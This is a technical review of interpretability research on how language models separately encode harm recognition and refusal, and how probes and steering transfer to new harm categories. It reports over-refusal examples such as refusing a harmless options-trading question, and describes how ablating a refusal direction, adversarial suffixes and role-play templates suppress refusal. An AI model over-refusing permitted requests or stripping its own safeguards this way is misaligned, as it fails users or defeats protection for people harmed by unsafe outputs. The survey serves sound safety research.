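# Harm recognition and refusal in language models, and how each carries over to new kinds of harm

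## What do harm recognition, refusal and transfer mean inside a language model?

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, but the models don't always do so. For example, Llama 3 Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, refused the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" The question is harmless, because a strangle is a common trade in financial options. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this refusal from tests on harmless prompts that contain words such as "kill" and "strangle".

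The model's computation may have registered the question as dangerous, or it may have registered the question as harmless and one alarming word triggered a refusal anyway. The reply reads the same in both cases, so researchers look inside the model for two signals, one that tracks whether a request is harmful (harm recognition) and one that tracks whether the model is about to refuse (refusal). They also study transfer, which is whether something learned from a few kinds of harm, such as fraud and hate speech, still works on a kind absent from training, such as privacy violations. This work needs access to a model's internal numbers, so nearly all of it uses models that anyone can download, mostly with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The largest commercial systems may behave differently.

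Harm and refusal combine into four cases:

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | Intended outcome | Over-refusal, as with the options question |
| **Harmful request** | Gap in the safety training | Intended outcome |

On most prompts, harm and refusal go together, so a signal that tracks one will seem to track the other. Only harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses can show which one the signal tracks. The number of these mismatched prompts depends heavily on the test set. Zhao's group found that models accepted almost nothing in AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, so they turned to SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, to find enough examples. Harder sets contain many mismatched prompts. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the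 Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 open models on 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts. Each model refused between 198 and 340 of the harmful prompts and between 23 and 123 of the harmless ones.

### Activations and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the token and the tokens before it and adds the result to the list, which thus works as a running total. This running vector is the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer and token are the model's activations there. If $x_i^{(l)}$ stands for the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, one layer makes two additions:

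$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention term brings in information from tokens 1 to $i$, but not from later tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the information at token $i$.

Software wraps the user's words in a chat template before the model processes them. The template is a fixed frame of special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. Two positions in the wrapped prompt matter for everything that follows:

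- The **last instruction token** is the final token of the user's own text. Since information only flows forward, it is the first position that can reflect the whole request.
- The **last prompt token** comes after the template's closing markers. The model computes the first word of its reply from this position, so the choice between answering and refusing must be readable there by the final layer.

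The closing markers between the two positions are identical for every request, so any difference in activations at the last prompt token comes from what the user wrote. Studies differ slightly in which position they use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and a position four tokens earlier for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Directions, probes and interventions

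The simplest way to look for a signal is the difference in means. A researcher collects two groups of prompts, $A$ and $B$, averages the activations $h(x)$ over each group at one layer and one token, and subtracts:

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The vector $d$ is the harm direction when $A$ contains harmful prompts, $B$ contains harmless ones, and the activations come from the last instruction token. It is the refusal direction when $A$ contains refused prompts, $B$ contains accepted ones, and the activations come from the last prompt token. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

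These definitions are conventions, and the result depends on which one is used. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) computed directions from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts in four small instruction-tuned models. One direction used the maximum of each activation value over the prompt's tokens, and the other used only the last prompt token. The two directions were about 73° apart in the same layer (a cosine of roughly 0.3), though each separated harmful from harmless prompts well.

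A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. A linear probe computes $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, a weighted sum of the activations converted to a probability, so its weights $w$ form a direction too. With only 100 training prompts per class, Mishra and colleagues found that $w$ pointed in almost the same direction as the difference in means (median cosine 0.999).

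A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Steering adds a multiple of the direction $d$ to the activations while the model processes a prompt, $h' = h + \alpha d$, where a negative $\alpha$ subtracts the direction. The researcher then observes how the reply changes. Ablation removes the activations' component along the direction, $h' = h - \hat{d}\hat{d}^\top h$, where $\hat{d}$ is $d$ scaled to length 1.

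### One direction for refusal, and its reading as harm

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these tools to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless training instructions at every layer and every template token after the instruction. For each model, they kept the candidate vector that best removed refusal when ablated and best caused it when added, with little other change in behaviour.

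Ablating the vector largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A permanent edit to the weights had the same effect as the ablation. In the largest model of each family, this edit changed the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by at most 1.5 points.

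The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model's behaviour. It was less clear what the vector represents, because it was computed from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and accepted nearly all the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this and said the vector might represent "harm" or "danger".

Zhao and colleagues list five papers from 2024 and 2025 that treat the refusal direction as the model's encoding of harmfulness, one of which interprets ablation as making the input look harmless to the model. This reading is natural because the vector came from a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and a refusal like the one about yoga even mentions danger. An experiment on adversarial suffixes, strings of odd text that make a model comply with a harmful request, fits this reading and a pure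 refusal signal equally well. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, such a suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction on harmful prompts to about the level seen on harmless ones, but it also made the model accept those prompts instead of refusing them.

Newer studies define the refusal direction by behaviour. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* both contrast prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it does not. Reblitz-Richardson also interprets the 2024 result more narrowly, as a measure of how easily an edit can remove refusal, which leaves open what the decision to refuse depends on. Other studies describe more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that whole cones of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language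 Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability, and found distinct directions that have similar effects when used for steering. Zhao's group had also reported a harm signal separate from refusal, so how each transfers to new kinds of harm is a separate question.

### Two conditions for transfer

A harm category is one kind of harm in a labelled taxonomy, which can be coarse or fine. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses 55 subcategories, with a separate linear probe for each. A category is unseen if the data used to train the probe or fine-tune the model contains no examples of it. A probe transfers to an unseen category if it separates that category's prompts from harmless ones. A fine-tuned model transfers if its new behaviour extends to that category's prompts.

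Let $v$ be a direction learned on the old categories, scaled to length 1. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean activation on harmful prompts from the new category and $\mu_0$ the mean on harmless prompts. The average new prompt outscores the average harmless prompt by

$$v^\top(\mu_c - \mu_0) = \lVert \mu_c - \mu_0 \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the new category's own harm direction. For the probe to work, $v$ has to point the right way, which means that $\theta$ must be well below 90°. One can split the new category's harm direction into a part that lies along the direction pooled over all categories, the general harm component, and a remainder, the category residual. A direction learned on other categories will tend to catch the general component and miss the residual.

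For $v$ to carry over to a new category, it must point the right way, and prompts from that category must also move the activations along it. A refusal direction can meet the first condition perfectly and still fail the second. Suppose that refusals look the same in every category, so that refused privacy prompts lie exactly where refused fraud prompts do. Suppose also that the model refuses only a fifth of the harmful privacy prompts, and that all accepted prompts, harmful or harmless, score alike. A detector built on the refusal direction then finds that fifth but cannot distinguish the rest from accepted harmless prompts. Comparing refusal directions between categories would not reveal this problem, because the comparison does not measure how often the model refuses.

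Mishra and colleagues put the same point in a formula. They write a harm score for model $m$ as

$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $J_m$ is a judgment drawn from features of the request, such as its topic and the act it asks for, and $P_m$ rises with the model's probability of refusing. A score that consists mostly of $P_m$ cannot catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer. On a set of reworded prompts, their detector at the last prompt token flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the models had refused and 18% of those counted as answered (medians over 15 models).

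### Ranking and thresholds

Studies of transfer often report AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. In the privacy example, if the model refuses no harmless prompts, the refused fifth of harmful prompts ranks above every harmless prompt and the other four fifths tie with them, so refusal has an AUROC of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

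AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. Suppose harmless prompts score between 0 and 1, harmful prompts from the old categories score between 4 and 5, and the designer sets the threshold at 2.5. If harmful prompts from a new category score between 1.5 and 2, the direction has transferred, because it still ranks all of them above the harmless prompts, but the threshold has not, so the detector catches none of them.

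The measured gaps are less extreme but still large. Llorente-Saguer reports a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters that reached an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the same study's small Gemma-3 model, a harm direction taken from the base model kept an AUROC of 0.92 when applied to the instruction-tuned version, but it caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75.1% for the tuned model's own direction. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to the weight AUROC gives to high false-alarm rates, at which nobody would run a detector.

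A model refuses some share of harmful prompts and some share of harmless ones, and these two rates give its refusals a fixed operating point. To compare a probe fairly with the model's refusals, Mishra and colleagues set the probe's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refuses.

### Leaving out a category or a dataset

A researcher holds out a category by removing every prompt about one kind of harm, such as privacy violations, from the training data. Holding out a dataset means removing one source, whose prompts may cover familiar kinds of harm in an unfamiliar style. A detector can pass either test and fail the other. AdvBench prompts end with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in Alpaca, a common companion set, typically do not. Llorente-Saguer stripped the closing punctuation because a detector could otherwise use it alone to tell the two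 sets apart almost perfectly. Such a detector would also score well on a held-out category of AdvBench without having learned anything about harm.

Such shortcuts are common. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time. Fomin also held out whole categories, but these were kinds of attack, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections, so the comparison does not test transfer to new kinds of harm.

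*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a steeper drop. A probe on Gemma-3-4B scored 99.6% on data like its training set and 29.5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Because HarmBench contains no harmless prompts, the second figure is only a detection rate at one fixed threshold and doesn't show how well the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. A direction that does well on a new benchmark hasn't necessarily transferred to new kinds of harm either, because its training data may have included the same kinds.

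### Weak labels

Weak labels are training labels from an imperfect source, such as a smaller model's judgment of whether a prompt is harmful, or a record of whether that model refused it. The harm judgments include the smaller model's mistakes about harm. The refusal records are wrong on exactly the mismatched prompts, because they label the options question as harmful and every accepted harmful request as harmless. Training on refusal records therefore teaches a probe to track refusal on the only prompts where refusal and harm differ, so the probe will be weak on any unseen category that the model seldom refuses.

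Refusal records are also noisy because many studies detect a refusal by searching the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the 15 models that Mishra and colleagues tested, opens some helpful answers with "As an AI", and the search counts these as refusals. The search also counts some refusals as answers. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in different words. So some of the 18% of "answered" prompts that Mishra and colleagues' detector flagged were probably refusals that the phrase list had missed.

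## What is the evidence that models encode harm and refusal separately?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied the open chat models Llama-2-Chat (7 billion parameters), Llama-3-Instruct (8 billion) and Qwen2-Instruct (7 billion). They argued that these models mainly encode harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the last prompt token. Some of their evidence is correlational, from comparing activations on different groups of prompts, and the rest comes from steering.

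### Refusal without the closing tokens

Zhao's group first gave each model harmful AdvBench instructions in two forms. One form used the normal chat template. The other left out the template's closing tokens, so the model had to start its reply straight after the user's last word. All three models refused less often in the second form:

| Model | Refusals with closing tokens | Refusals without closing tokens |
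|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

For example, Llama-2 refused to write a fake news article about a political candidate when the prompt included the full template. Without the closing tokens, it wrote a headline about an embezzlement investigation and began the story.

The drop suggests that the closing tokens contribute to refusal, but refusal can't arise only there, since each model still refused most of the instructions without them. Removing the tokens also gives the model an unfamiliar prompt. Chat training teaches a model to reply after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and without that marker it may continue the user's text instead, which would by itself make refusals rarer. The experiment justifies examining the two positions separately, but it doesn't show what the model encodes at either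 one.

### Where mismatched prompts fall

To find out what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues turned to mismatched prompts. At each layer $l$, they averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts to get one centre and those of accepted harmless prompts to get another. They then scored a new prompt's activation $h^l$ by which centre it resembled more:

$$s^l(h^l) = \cos\big(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}\big)$$

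A positive score means the prompt is closer to the centre of the refused harmful group, and a negative score means it is closer to that of the accepted harmless group. Because the two centres differ in both harm and refusal, the mismatched prompts are used to test which one the position encodes. An accepted harmful prompt should score above zero if the position encodes harm and below zero if it encodes refusal. For a refused harmless prompt, the signs are reversed.

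At the last instruction token, both kinds of mismatched prompt grouped by harm in all three models and across layers. At the last prompt token, they grouped by whether the model refused. This grouping by refusal appeared from early layers on in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2. The researchers also tested the tokens in between and the two tokens before the end of the instruction, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds grouped by harm in every model.

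These are group averages, so individual prompts can fall on the wrong side, and the paper notes that zero may not be the best dividing line. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, which consists of harmless questions containing alarming words, and the accepted harmless prompts included other XSTest questions. The refused harmful prompts came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, where most items are direct commands. A refused XSTest question could therefore be close to the centre of the accepted harmless prompts partly because it is worded like the XSTest questions in that group.

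The accepted harmful prompts raise a similar problem. According to an appendix, the group looked for them separately at each position. At the last instruction token, a prompt could count as accepted if the model answered it when the closing tokens were left out. Some of these may be AdvBench prompts that the model refuses in normal use, which could be expected to resemble other AdvBench prompts.

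Wording can't explain the whole pattern, though. The refused XSTest questions have the same wording at both positions, but at the last prompt token they cluster with the refused harmful prompts, which they resemble least in style. So the evidence that the last prompt token tracks refusal is stronger than the evidence that the last instruction token tracks harm.

### Harm and refusal scores for single prompts

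Averaging the score over all $L$ layers gives each prompt one number per position:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^l\big(h^l_{\text{inst}}\big), \qquad \Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^l\big(h^l_{\text{post}}\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{inst}}$ is the activation at the last instruction token and $h_{\text{post}}$ is the activation at the last prompt token. Each is compared with centres from the same token position. Zhao and colleagues call the resulting numbers the model's beliefs about harm and refusal, but they only measure which centre the activation is closer to.

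On Llama-2, the two scores rose and fell together for refused harmful and accepted harmless prompts. Refused harmless prompts had clearly negative harm scores, which suggests that the model refused them without encoding them as harmful. Many accepted harmful prompts had positive harm scores, so the model answered them even though its activations at the last instruction token resembled those for harmful requests. Other accepted harmful prompts had negative scores, so the harm signal was missing.

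The scores also show that a jailbreak can suppress refusal with or without weakening the harm signal. Arditi's group had found that an adversarial suffix lowers activation along the refusal direction, but their experiment did not establish whether the suffix also hides the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that suffixes and role-play templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score stayed high for some of the prompts. Some persuasive rewrites, which present a harmful request as, say, an educational exercise, pushed the harm score below zero too.

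### Steering harmless prompts into refusal

The group then added the harm direction or the refusal direction to the activations of harmless prompts, one layer at a time. On Llama-3, the harm direction worked best at layer 9, where it made the model refuse 94% of these prompts. The refusal direction reached 100% at layer 11. On Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harm direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The group suggests that a harm signal alone is sometimes not enough to trigger a refusal.

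The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama-2. For comparison, the activations of refused prompts had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted prompts averaged −0.14. A cosine of 0.1 is still well above chance, so the two directions are weakly related. Reblitz-Richardson puts the chance value at 0.012 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, as Llama-2's do.

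Both directions cause refusals, so these results fit two explanations. The harm direction might change how the model assesses the request, which then leads to a refusal. Or it might be a second, weaker refusal direction that affects the reply without changing the assessment. Telling these apart requires a task in which the model does something other than refuse when it judges a request harmful.

### The reply-inversion test

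Zhao and colleagues built such a task by reversing the usual link between harm and the wording of the reply. For a harmless request, it works as follows:

1. The researcher takes a request such as how to kill the lights in a room.
2. A question after the request asks whether it could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Without steering, the model should answer "No".
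4. The researcher adds either the harm direction or the refusal direction and runs the prompt again.
5. If the reply changes to "Certainly", the steering has reversed the model's answer about harm.

"Certainly" is a typical opening for a helpful reply, and "No" is a typical opening for a refusal. If a direction only pushes the model towards refusing, it should produce "No" in this test. If it makes the request seem harmful, it should produce "Certainly". A second version starts from harmful requests and subtracts the directions. On Qwen2, the results were:

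| Steering | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|
| Harmless request, harm direction added | Changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless request, refusal direction added | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmless request, refusal direction subtracted | Tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Harmful request, harm direction subtracted | Changes from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful request, refusal direction subtracted | Stays "Certainly" |

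The first row is the most informative. The harm direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests, at least some of the time, but here it makes the model say "Certainly". It could do both by making the request seem more harmful, because a harmful request normally calls for a refusal and in this test calls for "Certainly". If it always pushed towards refusal words, it would not produce "Certainly" here. Llama-3 is the clearest case, since the harm direction caused refusals of up to 94% of ordinary harmless requests and the reply-inversion results were similar to Qwen2's.

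The evidence is causal because the prompt stays the same and only the activations change. Correlations between prompts can't establish causation, since a harmful and a harmless prompt always differ in other ways too. Adding the harm direction produces "Certainly" and subtracting it produces "No", and there would be no obvious reason for this reversal if steering merely confused the model.

The pattern held for other wordings of the question. However, the models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request, so the group chose wordings to suit each model. This is a reasonable fix for small models, but it gives the experimenters some freedom to choose which version of the test they report.

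### What the refusal direction does in the test

The test says less about the refusal direction. Let $J$ be the strength of the model's judgment that a request is harmful, and let $R$ be any separate pressure towards refusal words. In a simple model, the preference for "Certainly" over "No" is

$$m = aJ - bR + c$$

with $a$ and $b$ positive. Adding the harm direction raises $m$, so it must raise $J$ by enough to outweigh any refusal pressure that it also creates. Adding the refusal direction lowers $m$ or leaves it low. This is what one would expect if the direction raises $R$ alone. But it would also happen if the direction raised $J$ as well, as long as $a\,\Delta J$ stayed smaller than $b\,\Delta R$. The refusal direction disturbs the very answer that is supposed to reveal the model's judgment.

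The other results for the refusal direction have the same weakness. Subtracting the direction from a harmless request tends to make the model answer "Certainly". Taken literally, this answer means that the model now considers the request harmful, which would be a strange effect of removing a refusal signal. More likely, the direction affects which of the two answer words the model picks. On harmful requests, the model already answers "Certainly", and subtracting the direction pushes it towards the same word, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model still judges the request harmful.

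The two interventions that produced opposite outcomes differed in the tokens they steered as well as the direction they added. Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, since they wanted to change only the model's representation of the request. They added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template's closing tokens, because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect on Qwen2.

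This failed attempt is a fairer comparison because both directions act on the request alone. The harm direction changes the answer, while the refusal direction barely does. In the simple model, this suggests that the refusal direction changes neither $J$ nor $R$ when applied to the request. However, the refusal direction comes from the closing tokens and may have little effect on other kinds of tokens, whatever it represents.

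In another experiment in the appendix, the researchers computed a direction from harmful and harmless prompts at each of several token positions, then added each direction to one fixed set of tokens before the question. On Qwen2 and Llama-3, the direction from the last instruction token was the most effective at turning "No" into "Certainly". The position where a direction is computed therefore affects how it changes the model's answer. But steering the request's tokens may favour a direction computed from the request, so a full test would add every direction at every position.

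### A replication with a random-direction control

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change its replies. To test whether an effect is specific to harm, researchers compare the harm direction with random directions scaled to the same length. If the random directions flip as many answers, the effect is not specific to harm.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harm half of the reply-inversion test on two newer models. An earlier attempt with the raw difference in means showed no effect, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the vector's size. In later runs, the harm direction flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B and 23% on Llama-3.1-8B.

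The Llama-3.1 result failed the control. When scaled to match the random directions, the harm direction flipped no replies. It instead shifted the replies towards the answer that the request was safe, the opposite of the prediction. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen2.5 result alone. That result extends the finding to a model with twice as many parameters as Qwen2-7B, but two-thirds of the replies did not flip.

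The failure on Llama-3.1 makes the steering evidence for separate harm and refusal signals less consistent across models than the original study suggests. It matters because Llama-3 gave the clearest results in that study and has the same architecture as Llama-3.1. Llama-3.1 may still have a separate harm signal, since the two studies may have differed in prompts, layers and steering strength, and the direction's effect clearly depends on strength.

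### The objection about token position

By definition, the harm direction and the refusal direction differ in both the prompts they contrast and the token they come from. But Zhao and colleagues computed the harmful centre and the refusal centre mainly from the same kind of prompt, AdvBench and JailbreakBench instructions that the models refused. Their harmless prompts were mostly ones that the models accepted. Their two directions therefore come from nearly the same comparison at two different tokens.

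In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from the same 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Only the token position differed, so a low cosine between the two directions shows that the model represents the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts differently at the two tokens. One token might encode harm and the other refusal, or the model might copy a single harm signal from one token to the other and store it in a different format.

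The cosine similarity between the two directions also depends on the layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that it peaked near layer 12 and fell through the late layers. In the original study, steering worked best on Llama-3 at layers 9 and 11. If Llama-3 has the same geometry, the directions affect behaviour most near the layers where they are most alike.

Reblitz-Richardson gives an example from GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. The harm direction came from pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. At the end of the request, this direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, with the two averages about five standard deviations apart. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction, taken from a later token, was only 0.16.

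When the refusal direction was also taken from the end of the request, its cosine with the harm direction was 0.977, using activations rescaled so that no single dimension dominates. Reblitz-Richardson warns against reading much into this figure, because the two directions come from overlapping comparisons. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one, then subtracting accepted from refused requests is almost the same as subtracting harmless from harmful ones, and at the same token the two must give almost the same direction. So neither the 0.977 nor the 0.16, which compared directions from different positions, proves whether harm and refusal are one signal or two.

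There is also a structural reason to expect a low cosine between positions. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use, with the participation ratio

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. If all the variance lies along one axis, the ratio is 1. If it spreads evenly over $k$ axes, the ratio is $k$. At the template token that hands over to the assistant, the ratio was about 9 to 15 in four models. At the last token of the content itself, it was 42 to 97 in the three models with a reported figure. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that directions for moral content and for the refusal decision would tend to be perpendicular for architectural reasons alone. The same reasoning should apply to a harm direction from the user's request, because the variation at the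 later token occupies a much narrower part of the space.

The activation at the last instruction token depends partly on which word or punctuation mark that token is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined how strongly prompts activated the harm direction in 75 training runs, and found that the token ending the instruction explained these values in 71 of them. AdvBench and Alpaca, which Zhao's group used, differ in their closing punctuation, so part of a harm direction computed from them may reflect how the prompts end. This would affect cosines and clustering more than the reply-inversion test, since there is no obvious reason for a punctuation signal to make a model call a harmless request harmful.

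### Comparisons at a fixed position

To find out how much of the separation comes from position, one can hold the token fixed and change the comparison instead. Let $\mu_{HR}$ be the mean activation on refused harmful prompts, $\mu_{HA}$ on accepted harmful prompts and $\mu_{NA}$ on accepted harmless prompts, all at the same token. The usual direction then splits into two parts:

$$\mu_{HR} - \mu_{NA} = \big(\mu_{HR} - \mu_{HA}\big) + \big(\mu_{HA} - \mu_{NA}\big)$$

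In the first part, every prompt is harmful and only the model's response differs. In the second, the model accepts every prompt and only the harmfulness of the prompts differs. The direction at a token mostly represents refusal if the first part dominates there, and harm if the second does.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions between groups of prompts at layer 20 and the second-to-last prompt token. The reference direction ran from refused harmful prompts to accepted harmless ones. A direction computed from training data for the same contrast had an average cosine of 0.70 with the reference, which is about the best agreement one could expect. The direction between refused and accepted harmful prompts reached 0.68, even though harm stayed constant. This supports the view that refusal dominates near the end of the prompt.

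Refusals of harmless prompts complicate this. In the same comparison, the direction from accepted to refused harmless prompts had a cosine of only 0.39 with the reference. A separate analysis in that paper took two directions from accepted harmless prompts, one to refused harmful prompts and one to refused harmless prompts, and found a cosine of only 0.10 to 0.12 between them. The two would align closely if the end of the prompt mainly carried one refusal signal independent of harm. The low cosine suggests that the refusal direction researchers usually measure is partly specific to harmful requests. This doesn't contradict the earlier clustering result, because a refused harmless prompt can be nearer to the refused harmful centre than to the accepted one and still differ from both.

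Other studies hold refusal constant and vary harm. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Siu and colleagues in which the direction between refused harmful and refused harmless prompts, taken at the last prompt token, could fail to cause refusals effectively. This would be expected if both groups share a refusal signal that the subtraction removes. Zhao and colleagues also cite two other 2025 studies that could separate accepted harmful prompts from accepted harmless ones in deeper layers, so some information about harm remains even when the model's behaviour is the same.

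Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each of the model's replies and used them to compute two new directions. For harm, they contrasted harmful replies with harmless ones. For refusal, they contrasted refusals with harmful replies, which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction.

At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the harm direction from the prompt aligned with the harm direction from the reply, and the two refusal directions also aligned. Each harm direction was nearly perpendicular to each refusal direction. The directions therefore grouped by concept, whereas they should have grouped by token position if position alone had caused the separation.

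Two caveats weaken this result. First, the group selected the range of layers that includes layer 27 using a score that is higher when layers show this same pattern, with a low cosine between harm and refusal and a high cosine between the prompt and reply versions of each. At layer 12, all four directions lay along a single axis. Second, a refusal that opens with an apology differs in vocabulary and tone from a set of instructions, so some of the refusal direction may simply reflect the words that the model has already written.

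These comparisons suggest that token position explains much of the low cosine reported between harm and refusal directions, and that the cosine alone is weak evidence. Position doesn't explain the reversal in clustering, because each mismatched prompt was compared with centres from the same token. It also doesn't explain why the harm direction can make a model refuse in one task and reply "Certainly" in another.

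### Larger models and reasoning models

Zhao and colleagues describe their work as proof that a separate encoding of harm exists, but say the finding may not generalise to models larger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones they tested. Chua and colleagues report the same four-direction pattern in five model families and extended the analysis to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The score they used to select layers followed nearly the same curve in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models when plotted against relative depth. This suggests that the geometry persists in larger models. But the score uses only cosines, so it doesn't show that steering the two directions has opposite effects in those models, as it did in the reply-inversion test.

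A different method avoids directions altogether. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied what each layer's attention and MLP components add to the residual stream. For harm, they trained linear probes on these additions. For refusal, they converted the residual stream $h$ into scores $z$ for every possible next token and compared a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal words with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance words:

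$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

A component writes refusal if what it adds raises this value. The researchers subtracted the average increase on harmless prompts from the average increase on harmful ones, which removes any push towards refusal common to both. They tested 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Harm was already readable in the base models, before chat training made the MLP components write refusal more strongly.

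The method can also compare the two signals at the same token. Weng and colleagues did this for six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. They made the comparison at several points, including a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. The harm probes stayed above chance at every point, although their accuracy fell during the reasoning and recovered when the answer began.

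By contrast, the MLP components wrote little refusal during the reasoning, and the amount did not build up. It then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the position from which the model produces the first token of its answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at that position was 13.94. Token position can't explain the difference between harm and refusal, because at some tokens within the reasoning, information about harm was present but there was little sign of refusal.

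However, the refusal measure could miss a plan to refuse that is already present in the activations. It depends on which words the model is likely to produce next, and a model in the middle of its reasoning is unlikely to produce the opening words of a refusal, even if it will refuse later. There is some evidence for such a signal in GPT-OSS-20B, where Reblitz-Richardson found a refusal direction within the reasoning itself. Its cosine with the harm direction was 0.49, so the two still partly overlapped, but far less than at the end of the request, where the cosine was 0.977.

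## What does the refusal decision take from the model's recognition of harm?

Harm and refusal can be separate signals even if one causes the other. To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model must carry information from the request forward to the last prompt token and turn it into a refusal. Steering some models by adding the harm direction makes them refuse harmless requests, which shows that some such connection exists, but not how much of the model's information about a request affects the decision.

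The connection between recognizing harm and refusing matters most for new kinds of harm. Suppose a model recognizes a privacy violation as harmful, but its refusals depend on a cue that privacy requests lack, such as signs of physical danger. The model would answer the request even though a probe would detect the harm in its activations.

### The narrow channel at the last prompt token

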